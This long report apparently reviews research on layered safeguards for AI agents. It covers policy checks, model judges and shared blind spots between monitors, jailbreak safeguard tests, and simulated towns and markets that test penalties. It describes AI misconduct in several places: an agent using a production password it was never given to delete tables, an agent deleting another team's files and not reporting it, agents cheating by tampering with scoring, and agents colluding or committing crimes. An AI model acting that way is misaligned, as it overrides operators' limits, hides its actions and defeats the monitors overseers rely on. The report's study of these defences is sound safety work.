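With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. With policies enforced on both agents, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks to measure the effect of the added machinery, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent. Someone must also label the data sources correctly. The design assumes that the user and the model are trustworthy, so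 it does not protect against an engineer who names the wrong database, or a model that makes a mistake while using only trusted data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for designers, simple enough to apply without new software. It lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

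Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change data or communicate externally. An email assistant that reads messages from strangers, sees the whole inbox and sends replies has all three, so a planted message could make it forward private mail. The designer can limit it to trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or have a person confirm what it sends. If the job needs all three properties, someone has to supervise the agent. Meta concedes that this requirement suits background work badly, since nobody may be there to supervise.

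The rule's main weakness for this purpose is that it deals only with injection. One of Meta's examples of an acceptable design is a coding agent that can change production systems but reads only trusted data. That agent could delete a customer table by mistake without breaking the rule. Meta says the rule does not cover mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

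### One deletion through every layer

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places controls at every stage of an agent's work: filters on its inputs, checks on its plan, gates and sandboxes when it acts, diagnostics afterwards, and logs throughout. An operator could use similar controls to protect the test database from the earlier example if the agent found the production password in the configuration file and decided to use it to finish deleting the old tables.

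The instruction to leave production alone has failed to stop the agent, so the next defence is the limits on which files it can read. Somebody left the configuration file containing the password in the project folder, so the limits allow the agent to read it. If the operator had shared only the cleanup scripts with the sandbox, the agent would never have seen the password.

The agent now proposes a delete command. A rule like Progent's compares the address in the command with the list of test servers and blocks the command. If the operator lets the agent run any script, the rule may have only the script's name to check and may allow it. Microsoft's engineers recently closed a similar gap, which had let the agent take a blocked action through a different tool.

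A model judge may receive the engineer's request and the agent's recent steps as well as the command, so it could detect that the agent has switched to a password nobody gave it. But it may also accept the agent's explanation. If the judge approves the command, the engineer still has to confirm it and may recognise the production server by name. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends that fixed code decide when a person must review an action, because a model making that decision might find reasons not to ask.

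Once the engineer clicks "approve", the remaining protection does not depend on anyone understanding the command. The egress control checks the destination and refuses a connection to production. If that control fails, the database checks what the account may do. The production password here carries full rights, so the database deletes the tables. A backup can restore them, unless the same password also gives access to the backups.

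| Layer | Information it acts on | What it may share with another layer |
|---|---|---|
| Training and instructions | Everything the agent has read | The underlying model, with the judge |
| File limits | File locations | The operating system, with the egress control |
| Tool-call rule | Tool name and values | The list of test servers, with the egress control |
| Model judge | The request, the command and recent steps | The command's wording, with the reviewer |
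| Review | The command on screen and the engineer's own knowledge | The command's wording, with the judge |
| Egress control | Destination address | The list of test servers, with the tool-call rule |
| Database account | Login and type of operation | The password, with the backup |
| Backup | A schedule, whatever the agent does | The password, with the database account |

A misleading server name could fool both the judge and the engineer. The deterministic layers can also share a weakness, which is easier to overlook. The rule and the egress control both rely on a list of test servers, and an administrator might use the same list to decide which accounts the agent gets. If someone has put a production server on that list, all three layers will allow the deletion while working as designed. If each layer is wrong in 2% of cases and half of those errors come from the list, all three fail together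 in about 1% of cases, whereas the product rule gives 0.0008%.

Another layer is most useful if it uses information that the other layers don't. For example, the database could refuse to delete any table that customers had used in the past day. That check would still work if the list were wrong, the judge were fooled and the engineer were in a hurry.

### What the surveys find missing

Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers from 2023 to October 2025 and counted 60 defence methods and 51 attack methods. They found a general trade-off between flexibility and security, because each freedom that makes an agent more useful, such as lasting memory or the ability to choose its own tools, also gives attackers another way to attack it.

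The defences are unevenly spread, however. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* sorts 116 papers into a grid by layer of the agent system and by how long an attack takes to become apparent. The seven layers are the base model, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination with other agents, the wider ecosystem of suppliers and add-ons, and governance. The first three time categories are within one call to the model, within a session, and across several sessions. The fourth covers attacks hidden in a model's weights or training data, and harmful behaviour with no identifiable trigger.

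Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven. The gaps include attacks that reach an agent through its suppliers and unfold over several sessions. No benchmark in the survey tested the two slowest categories of attack, so an operator has no standard way to compare how well products defend against them.

The number of gaps is uncertain. Only 18 of the papers were mainly about defences, a single author assigned all the papers to the grid, and the survey does not claim its counts are accurate to better than one paper. It also leaves out most of what companies have built but not described in research papers. The broader finding, that slow attacks have received little attention, is better supported. It still holds when the least-cited recent papers are removed, and it fits the systems described above, most of which check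 one action at a time.

Slow failures do not require an attacker. An agent might save a note in March that a server is only a test copy, then rely on that note in June to delete a table there, after the company has put the server into production. The command looks normal to a judge that sees only the current session. Azure SRE Agent once shut down a machine after matching the situation to a memory of an earlier case, and its engineers now want current evidence before an action goes ahead.

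### Official guidance and agent identity

Governments have started to address the same problems. Anthropic's engineers regard containment as only one part of an agent's security. For governance and monitoring, they refer readers to guidance on adopting agentic AI from six agencies. Australia's Cyber Security Centre led the work, and the other agencies include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The engineers also refer readers to a project on agent identity and authorisation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

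Agent identity is a sensible subject for a common standard, because companies handle it in different ways. Microsoft advises that an agent should never share its user's identity, because the operator then couldn't give the agent narrower permissions, cancel its access separately or tell from the logs which of them acted. In Anthropic's Cowork, the virtual machine gets its own session token, but the company's engineers leave open whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions. They suspect the answer is a mixture.

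Azure SRE Agent has its own identity. When that identity lacks permission for an action, the agent can temporarily use a person's permissions, but only if a user with the agent's administrator role authorises it. This arrangement is practical, but the need for the administrator's approval is the only thing that stops the agent from using the administrator's much wider rights.

A separate identity is not enough on its own. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. In the database example, giving the agent its own account would have prevented the deletion only if the operator had also withheld the right to delete.

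## Experiments on whether safeguards miss the same actions

Microsoft describes the layers of its agent as independent, but measuring how often they fail together requires testing several layers on the same harmful actions. In October 2025, Dung and Mai knew of no dedicated research on which AI safety techniques fail together. A year later, Yang published a study of safeguards that check an agent's actions before they run. A set of fixed rules and a model judge missed mostly different harmful actions, while two model judges often missed the same ones. However, the main test data came from Yang's own project, and the contrast was weaker on another team's data.

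### Rules and model judges on the same actions

Yang used 1,119 written examples of actions an agent might propose, each labelled "allow", "warn" or "block". Yang counted misses on the 560 harmful examples, which are those labelled "block". They include commands that destroy data, expose passwords or send files to an outside address.

The deterministic layer has 174 rules, each matching a pattern in the action's text. The rules come from AgentTrust, a program Yang developed to check agents' actions. The four model judges were GPT-5.5 and three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Each judge received the tool and the content of the action, rated five kinds of risk and gave a verdict.

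Yang hid the human-written description that accompanied each action, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that revealed the action was harmful. On one of the study's three sets of actions, an additional judge stopped every harmful action when it was shown the descriptions but failed to stop seven when they were hidden.

The rules alone missed 75 of the harmful actions (13.4%) and Opus alone missed 59 (10.5%). About eight shared misses (1.4%) would be expected under the product rule, and there were seven (1.3%). Haiku alone also missed 59, so the expected number of misses shared with Opus was about six (1.1%), but there were 29 (5.2%). An operator already using Opus would therefore catch 52 more of these harmful actions by adding the rules but only 30 more by adding Haiku, even though Haiku alone missed fewer than the rules did.

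### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang converts such results into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate:

layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, or √(p₁p₂) for two layers. If n layers each miss a share g of harmful actions and fail independently, their joint miss rate is gⁿ, and the formula gives n.

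Haiku and Opus each missed 10.54%, so g is 0.1054 and its logarithm is −2.25. Their joint miss rate was 0.0518, which has a logarithm of −2.96. Dividing −2.96 by −2.25 gives 1.32, so the two judges were equivalent to about 1.32 independent layers. For the rules and Opus, −4.38 / −2.13 gives 2.06 layers. This is above 2 because their misses overlapped slightly less than chance would produce, but with only seven joint misses, the 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 2.5.

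The figures also depend on how one counts a fourth possible verdict, "review", which sends the action to a person. The results so far treat it as a catch. Yang's strict count treats it as a miss, because nothing has stopped the action yet. On the strict count, the results for some of the combinations are:

| Stack | Harmful actions that every layer missed (of 560) | Worth in independent layers |
|---|---|---|
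| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

Every pair of judges was worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules paired with any one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together let through 19 harmful actions, more than the rules and any single judge let through together. The estimate in the last row is based on only two joint misses, so that stack could be worth anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.8 layers.

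The measure can overstate how much a weak layer adds. Yang also tried a crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions. Suppose it is paired with a judge that misses 10.5%, and it catches nothing that the judge misses. The blocklist then adds no protection, but the formula still gives 1.87 layers because the blocklist's high miss rate raises g. Yang therefore reports the minimum possible value beside each result. On the strict count, that minimum was at most 1.17 for the judge pairs and at most 1.09 for the pairs with the 174 rules, so unequal miss rates do not explain the difference between the two kinds of pair.

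### Judges from different companies

Using a second judge from another company might reduce the overlap, and Yang's data offer weak support for this. On the strict count, GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge were worth 1.34 to 1.44 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude judges. But the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older run with no record of the exact model version or settings, and GPT-5.5 flagged actions for review unusually often.

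Yang therefore tested a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, and recorded the details of every request. Pairs of DeepSeek and each of the other four judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, hardly more than a pair of Claude judges. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5, which came from different companies and were run separately, were worth 1.26 layers together. Yang concludes that, among the pairs with reliable records, using judges from different companies gave no advantage.

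Research on other tasks has also found that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Their errors were correlated, especially when the models came from the same developer, had the same underlying design, or were more accurate. If that is still true, upgrading two judges may mean that they miss fewer harmful actions but share more of the misses that remain. Yang also cites a 2025 paper by Goel and colleagues, which found that models that share more errors are worse at overseeing one another.

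*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The average was 0.78 after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. This is weaker evidence about judges, because some of the correlation arises when an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

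It is not clear why the judges in Yang's test missed so many of the same actions. Eckhardt and Lee showed that separate systems can fail together simply because some cases are harder than others. Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which other layers were used to measure difficulty and how review was counted. Another possibility is that disguised commands, such as encoded ones, fooled all the judges in the same way. Two judges in fact missed the same action less often when the command was disguised, but no pair had more than three such joint misses, which is too few to rule out this explanation.

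### A better rule set that added nothing

Companies usually report how well a safeguard performs by itself, which Yang shows can be misleading. Yang's example is a pack of extra rules for cloud services. On the strict count, the pack cut the miss rate of the rules alone by a fifth, from 13.9% to 11.1%.

Yang then measured what different layers would add to three judges. For each of the four ways to choose three judges out of four, Yang counted the harmful actions that all three missed and the additional layer caught, then added up the four counts. The total was 86 for the original rules, 22 for a fourth judge, and 9 for the crude blocklist, despite its miss rate of 86%. Adding the cloud pack to the rules left the total at 86, for exactly the same actions. On the set of actions where the pack helped most, all four judges had already caught everything that it newly caught.

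Knight and Leveson had similarly suspected that software testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one program and leave the shared ones. Here the pack removed only misses on actions that the judges would have caught anyway. On the set where it helped most, Yang's measure for the rules plus Haiku fell from 1.76 layers to 1.56, although the pair let through the same number of harmful actions as before. An operator trying to maximise the number of layers would therefore have rejected the pack, even though it improved the rules and did no harm.

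The result is based on a single pack and fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so other additions to the rules might well help. A company choosing what to add should first look at the actions that its existing layers all miss. In the database example, if the company's judge already stops commands with an obvious production address, a rule that matches the same address would add little. A rule that blocks any deletion without a recent backup might catch some of the commands the judge misses.

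### Human review and model versions

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other judges each did so for between 2 and 17. If "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of harmful actions and was easily the most accurate judge. If "review" counts as a miss, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8%, about as many as Haiku or Opus missed when "review" counted as a catch.

Five of Yang's conclusions changed between the lenient and strict counts. Two concerned GPT-5.5's accuracy and how far its misses overlapped with those of other judges. The apparent benefit of using a judge from a second company halved on the strict count. GPT-5.5 also seemed to catch 21 actions that the three Claude judges had missed, but in 8 of those cases it only asked for review. The advantage of rules plus a judge over two judges was clearer on the strict count. On the largest set of actions, it was statistically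 significant in all twelve comparisons, compared with six on the lenient count.

The right count depends on what the reviewer does with escalated actions. GPT-5.5 missed eight harmful actions outright. If a reviewer stopped half of the 47 it escalated, the combined miss rate would be about 5.6%, far from either published figure. If nobody is available to review an action and the software lets it run after a delay, the strict count applies.

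Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but was also surprised to find that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions. Twelve of these batches followed a refusal, which might have alerted an operator. In 36 of the 50, the only sign of the switch was the model name in each call's record. Yang had planned to base the main analysis on the version that answered most often. That would have left only 279 harmful actions with verdicts from every layer, so Yang used all the batches and reported the departure from the plan.

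The substitution affected some kinds of actions more than others. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the set least like the rules' own benchmark, but 32% of those in the benchmark itself. Yang draws no conclusion about the reason. An operator who tests a judge may therefore be testing a different model from the one that will check the most unusual actions.

Versions of the same model can differ widely in how many harmful actions they miss. Sonnet 5 missed 95, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run with fixed versions. However, Sonnet 4.6 also wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. Test conditions also affected the results. Opus 4.8 missed 72 harmful actions in the later run, but 48 in an earlier one with different instructions and larger batches.

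The pattern of overlap was much more stable than the miss rates. In the run with fixed versions, two judges counted as 1.20 to 1.37 layers under the strict count, while the rules plus one judge counted as 1.88 to 2.18. This is probably the strongest evidence that the contrast does not depend on a particular judge version.

### How far the result carries

Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. Yang ran a planned test of whether a judge's miss changes the odds that the rules miss the same action by at most a factor of two. No pairing of the rules with a judge passed after correction for the number of tests. For the rules and GPT-5.5, on the lenient count, the data were compatible with a judge's miss multiplying those odds by anything from about a third to ten. Yang detected no overlap beyond chance, but the test could have missed some.

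The rules also had an advantage on most of the actions, because AgentTrust's developers had tuned them on one of the three sets (300 actions) and added missing rules after testing them on another (630 actions). The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in each. They missed 52.9% in the third set, which covers cloud identity, databases and other areas that the standard rules were not written for. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently.

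The third set had only 87 harmful actions and excluded examples on which the original label and a human annotator disagreed, so it contained few borderline actions. On each of the three sets, the rules paired with a judge did better than two judges, but the margins of error overlapped. The difference between the two groups is clear only in the pooled data.

To see whether the result held elsewhere, Yang tested the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 examples of risky shell code from another research team. Every layer missed most of them. The rules missed 431, and the judges missed between 336 and 407 on the strict count. Yang measured overlap on a scale where 0 means the other layer also missed everything the better layer missed, and 1 means the two layers' misses were independent. The rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, down from 0.86 to 1.10 in the main test. Two judges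 paired together scored 0.11 to 0.19. Pairing a judge with the rules still worked better than pairing it with another judge, but by a smaller margin, and much of the overlap between the rules and the judges came from examples that were hard for every layer.

Another limit is that Yang did not test permissions or sandboxes. The deterministic layer in this test reads the text of a command, as the judges do. A database permission does not depend on the wording, so its failures may overlap even less with a judge's, or it may share some other weakness with the judge, such as a wrong list of servers.

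The harmful actions were also not adapted to get past the layers. Attackers who tailor their methods to a defence have defeated published defences against both prompt injection and attempts to make a model ignore its safety training. The joint miss rates therefore apply better to mistakes and unsophisticated attacks than to a determined opponent or a persistent agent.

### What a control without safeguards adds

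Yang compares the overlap between judges with results from a study of seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The version Yang cites reported correlations (φ) of 0.30 to 0.75 between two safeguards' misses. The revised version, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), added a control that makes such figures harder to interpret.

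Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attack that could adapt to each safeguard it faced, using 100 harmful requests and an older open model, Vicuna-7B. When they repeated the attack with no safeguard, the successes in separate runs had an average φ of 0.62. Leaving aside the strongest safeguard, φ for the different pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair exceeded the no-safeguard average by more than 0.03, which was well within the noise, so these correlations alone don't show that the safeguards share a weakness.

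Much of the overlap existed before anyone added a safeguard, because some requests were easier to get an answer to than others. This difference accounted for 71% of the correlation among the weaker safeguards. Those safeguards are still not independent, and an operator faces the same joint failures whatever their cause. However, the operator cannot use the φ values to tell which two safeguards share a weakness.

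A further test gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts. Two of the seven blocked none of them, and two more blocked fewer than 4%. Safeguards that block nothing let through the same prompts, so their φ of nearly 1 doesn't show whether they would fail together if they worked. This explanation is less plausible for Yang's main test, where the judges caught most harmful actions, but Yang had no equivalent control.

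Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that a safeguard's strength depended heavily on the attack. The best safeguard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers, cut the success rate of the first attack from 74% to 3%. A second kind of automated attack got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts. An assessor who used only the first attack would have greatly overrated the safeguard.

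These experiments used two small models that are several years old, and each attack was a single message to a chat model. They measured harmful answers, not harmful actions, so the percentages should not be applied to agents. Experiments on agents would also need a control, because some harmful actions will be harder to detect than others.

### How often the model misbehaves at all

The safeguards' miss rate matters less if the agent rarely attempts anything harmful. The security company Gray Swan publishes one measure of this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repetitions of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary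 it should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report it.

Gray Swan has published results of the cheating test for 20 models. The figures for seven of them, as of early December 2026, are:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
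| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The report also mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously.

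The choice of model can matter as much as an additional layer. In 1,000 runs like Gray Swan's, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 8 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 628 times. If safeguards missed 1.3% of these cases, as the rules and Opus did in Yang's test, about 0.1 would get through with the first model and 8 with the second. This calculation assumes the same miss rate for both models, which may well be wrong. A model that no longer takes obvious shortcuts might still take ones that are also hard for a monitor to recognise.

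A model that rarely cheats may still be vulnerable to attackers. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack models with jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, the attack success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Even a 0.3% success rate is high if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 26% of the time. Real attempts are related, so an attacker who repeats much the same failed idea will do worse, and one who learns from each failure may do better. An operator therefore learns little from the success rate of single attempts unless the safeguards also limit how often somebody can try.

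### What an assessor would have to measure

Yang recommends choosing safeguards that work in different ways and then testing the full set together. Alotaibi and Ahmed doubt that the correlation between pairs of safeguards is a good guide for choosing them, because they could not tell from their own figures which safeguards were near-substitutes. They agree with Yang about testing the full set, and their results show what testing each safeguard separately can overlook.

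With the strongest safeguard removed, an attack on the remaining six together succeeded for 57% of harmful requests. When the six were attacked separately, only 47% of requests got past every one of them. The best of the six let through 65% on its own. Combining them therefore lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the 18-point reduction expected from the separate tests.

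The full stack also refused more harmless requests than its seven safeguards did when tested separately. Out of 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused in at least one of the separate tests. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that had passed every separate test. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives, which can affect both its answer and the later checks. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the full stack refused 398. An assessment that counted only the harmful requests it stopped would have missed that the system was unusable.

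Layers can break one another. *The Price of Safety* (2026) combined four defences for an agent's memory, and one of them could no longer reach the stored data. The researchers noticed because it failed on every question, and they repaired it before the reported tests. They point out that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result. Similarly, a company's monitor that has lost access to the agent's log might raise no alarms and appear to be working well.

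The assessor also needs to run the agent without safeguards to find out which harmful actions it would complete without them. One or two repetitions may not be enough. On their second model, Alotaibi and Ahmed first obtained a φ of 0.50 between two unprotected runs. After a third run, the average fell to 0.30 and no longer supported the conclusion they would have drawn from the first two. They recommend reporting this baseline and the type of attack alongside any figure for overlap.

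The number of test actions limits how much an assessor can conclude about a strong stack. In Yang's test, seven joint misses among 560 harmful actions are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 2.6% for similar actions. An operator who expects the agent to attempt 1,000 such actions a year should therefore plan for about 5 to 26 to get through.

Yang asks assessors to state which verdicts count as stopping an action, to record which model answered each call, and, if a layer often asks for review, to report results both with and without review counted as a stop. GPT-5.5 escalated 47 harmful actions, but Yang's test had no human reviewers, so nobody knows how many of those actions a person would have stopped. For a stack that relies on review, the assessor would have to show those actions to the people who will do the reviewing, mixed with as many harmless requests as they normally see.

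## Experiments on whether penalties change what AI agents do

To find out whether a penalty prevents harmful actions, researchers have to let agents misbehave, punish them and see what they do next. Testing safeguards on a fixed set of harmful actions cannot show this. Experiments in simulated towns, markets and simple games have had conflicting results. In one town, sanctions had no visible effect on the agent that received nearly all of them. In a simulated market, escalating fines cut severe collusion from half of the runs to about one in eighteen.

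### A town with four crimes

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes CoordX World, a simulated town of ten AI agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues modelled it on Emergence World, an earlier simulation by the company Emergence AI, in which a town running on a Grok model turned violent and lost all ten of its agents within four days. They wanted a worst case, so they ran every agent on a newer Grok model.

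Each agent has its own profile and takes one turn per game hour. It can use 39 tools, most of them for ordinary activities such as talking, working and voting. Four are for crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. From the second study on, punching and intimidating gave the criminal extra Influence, a score that determines what an agent earns at work.

The researchers completed 79 main runs in four studies, and registered their hypotheses before each study began. The first three studies compared several ways of dealing with crime:

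- **No enforcement.** Crimes have no official consequences.
- **Sanctions with uncertain proof.** A victim or witness can report a crime. The report succeeds with the probability that police in New South Wales, Australia, take legal action over such a crime, which is 48.6% for intimidation. If it succeeds, the criminal receives a sanction immediately.
- **Sanctions with a signed record.** Every action leaves a digitally signed entry, so a report of a real crime always succeeds.
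- **Refusal.** Software checks each action before it takes effect and refuses all four crime tools.

Refusal left no crimes in any run, and in the first study it blocked 87 attempts over three runs. Signing every action without using the record made no clear difference. Runs averaged 8.7 crimes with signatures and 12.3 without, but single runs ranged from 0 to 33. Other runs allowed a quota of each crime, and in one of them the agents used up their quota of intimidation and moved on to punching.

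Later studies tested the sanctions. One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes, so the table separates it from the other nine. Each row gives the total for five runs, which lasted three game days in Study 2 and two in Study 3.

| Study and condition | All crimes | By Anchor | By the other nine | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 | 0 |
| Study 2, sanctions, uncertain proof | 267 | 249 | 18 | 17 |
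| Study 2, sanctions, signed record | 260 | 251 | 9 | 11 |
| Study 2, refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study 3, sanctions, uncertain proof | 154 | 126 | 28 | 21 |
| Study 3, sanctions, signed record | 118 | 107 | 11 | 36 |

Study 2 had more crime with sanctions than with no enforcement. But most criminals faced little risk of punishment, because agents could report a crime only at the police station and seldom made the trip. They reported 43 of 267 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 of 260 when there was a signed record.

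Agents in Study 3 could file reports from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. The signed record raised the share of reports that succeeded from 42% to 92%. The only reports that failed with the record were three that matched no crime. Agents committed fewer crimes with the record than without it in four of the five pairs of runs.

After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the punished agent committed another crime, with a median delay of one game hour, which means its next turn. Seven of the eight exceptions came so close to the end of a run that the agent hardly had time to reoffend. Criminals also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

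### Whether the town was a fair test

Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in Study 3, so the finding about punished agents is almost entirely about one profile. That profile includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty. Punishing an agent for conflict will do little to discourage it if its operator asked for conflict. Anchor committed a crime about every two game hours on average, so a crime an hour after a sanction was not unusual.

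The sanctions were also too weak to deter an agent that did weigh them. By Hyland-Wood and colleagues' own rough calculation, an act of intimidation gained 80 points of Influence and a proven report cost 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected cost was:

signed record: 0.33 × 210 ≈ 69

uncertain proof: 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34

Crime was profitable in both conditions, so under Becker's theory a purely self-interested agent would have offended too. To make intimidation unprofitable, agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes with the signed record and more than 78% with uncertain proof. With the record, doubling the penalty would have raised the expected cost to about 139, well above the gain. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish an agent that ignores penalties from one that noticed they were too small.

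Some evidence suggests that Anchor would also have ignored a larger penalty. In six extra pairs of runs in Study 2, the researchers compared the town with and without the effects of Influence, and crime fell in only three of the six when they switched those effects off. If taking away the reward does not clearly reduce crime, a larger fine in the same currency may not either. Six pairs is very little evidence, especially since the five Study 2 runs with the signed record had between 2 and 123 crimes each under identical rules. That variation also makes it unsafe to conclude from Study 2 that sanctions increased crime.

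Enforcement seems to have deterred the other nine agents more. In Study 2, their crimes fell from 39 with no enforcement to 18 and 9 with sanctions. In Study 3, they committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 with the signed record. They received only three sanctions in total in Study 3, so any effect enforcement had on them there came mostly from what they had read or seen happen to Anchor. The prompt may have influenced them, since it told agents in the uncertain condition that a reported crime "may be proven" and those in the signed-record condition that it "is always proven". Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it.

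Even this success is doubtful. Study 3 had no runs without enforcement, so the only baseline is Study 2, where the nine agents committed 2.6 crimes per game day without enforcement. In Study 3 they committed 2.8 per game day with sanctions and uncertain proof, and 1.1 with the signed record. The comparison is rough because the Study 3 runs were shorter, but it gives no evidence that uncertain sanctions restrained the agents.

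Refusal worked by construction, since a tool call that never runs cannot harm anybody. The main strength of this result is that it does not depend on how the agents respond to penalties. But it assumes that the software had no flaws, and the agents had no means of attacking it. The researchers did not measure lies, insults or other harm that agents could do with permitted tools. They also had an interest in the outcome, because two of them designed the CoordX protocol that keeps the signed record and all three designed the system of rules that refuses actions. They published their code and data and reported every run, which should make it easier for others to repeat the work with larger penalties and an agent less intent on crime.

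### When the enforcer cheats

The fourth study split the ten agents among three organisations and tested what would happen if one organisation ran the whole town dishonestly. That organisation owned Anchor, hosted the software that refused crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. In the runs where it was honest, no crimes occurred.

In other runs, the researchers programmed the host to cheat. It let its own agents' crimes through, deleted them from the log and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents. Over five runs, Anchor committed 71 crimes. The host rejected all 42 genuine complaints and upheld all 55 of its own false ones, punishing an innocent agent each time.

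A single cause could make refusal, record and sanctions all fail, so they were not three independent layers. Hyland-Wood and colleagues then gave each organisation its own copy of the record and required the other organisations to approve every action. In five runs, the same cheats produced no crimes and no false convictions. As the researchers say, this follows from the rules of the simulation, but it still usefully illustrates why a party should not run the enforcement system that is supposed to restrain it.

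The agents did little to protect themselves. Agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. The researchers had expected the cheated agents to stop complaining or to retaliate. No agent proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although all of them could have. An operator should not count on agents to notice that a safeguard has stopped working.

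### Fines and contracts that changed behaviour

Penalties have worked most clearly in a simulated market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two agents run competing firms and decide how much of each of two products to make. Left alone, such agents often divide the market, so that each firm specialises in one product and faces little competition. The researchers tested three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran each set of rules 90 times.

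With no rules against collusion, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the prompt reduced this only to 44%, and average collusion between two GPT-5 Mini agents rose. The third set of rules added enforcement by a program with fixed thresholds, which checked for signs of market division and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs, and average collusion fell for all six pairs.

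Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give essentially Becker's condition for deterrence, which is that the expected penalty must be at least as large as the extra profit from collusion. Suppose collusion raises a firm's profit from $1,000 to $1,200 a round. A fine of 35% of that $1,200 would be $420, so collusion becomes unprofitable once the probability of a fine exceeds about 48%. If the fine were the whole $1,200, the threshold would be about 17%.

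But besides imposing fines, the enforcement program sent both firms a notice before each round with their current status, the penalties and guidance on how to recover. Some of the improvement may have come from repeatedly telling the agents what they were doing wrong. A further condition with the same notices but no fines would have shown how much. The program also looked for much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so agents might have learned to avoid those patterns and found another way to keep prices high, a risk the researchers mention.

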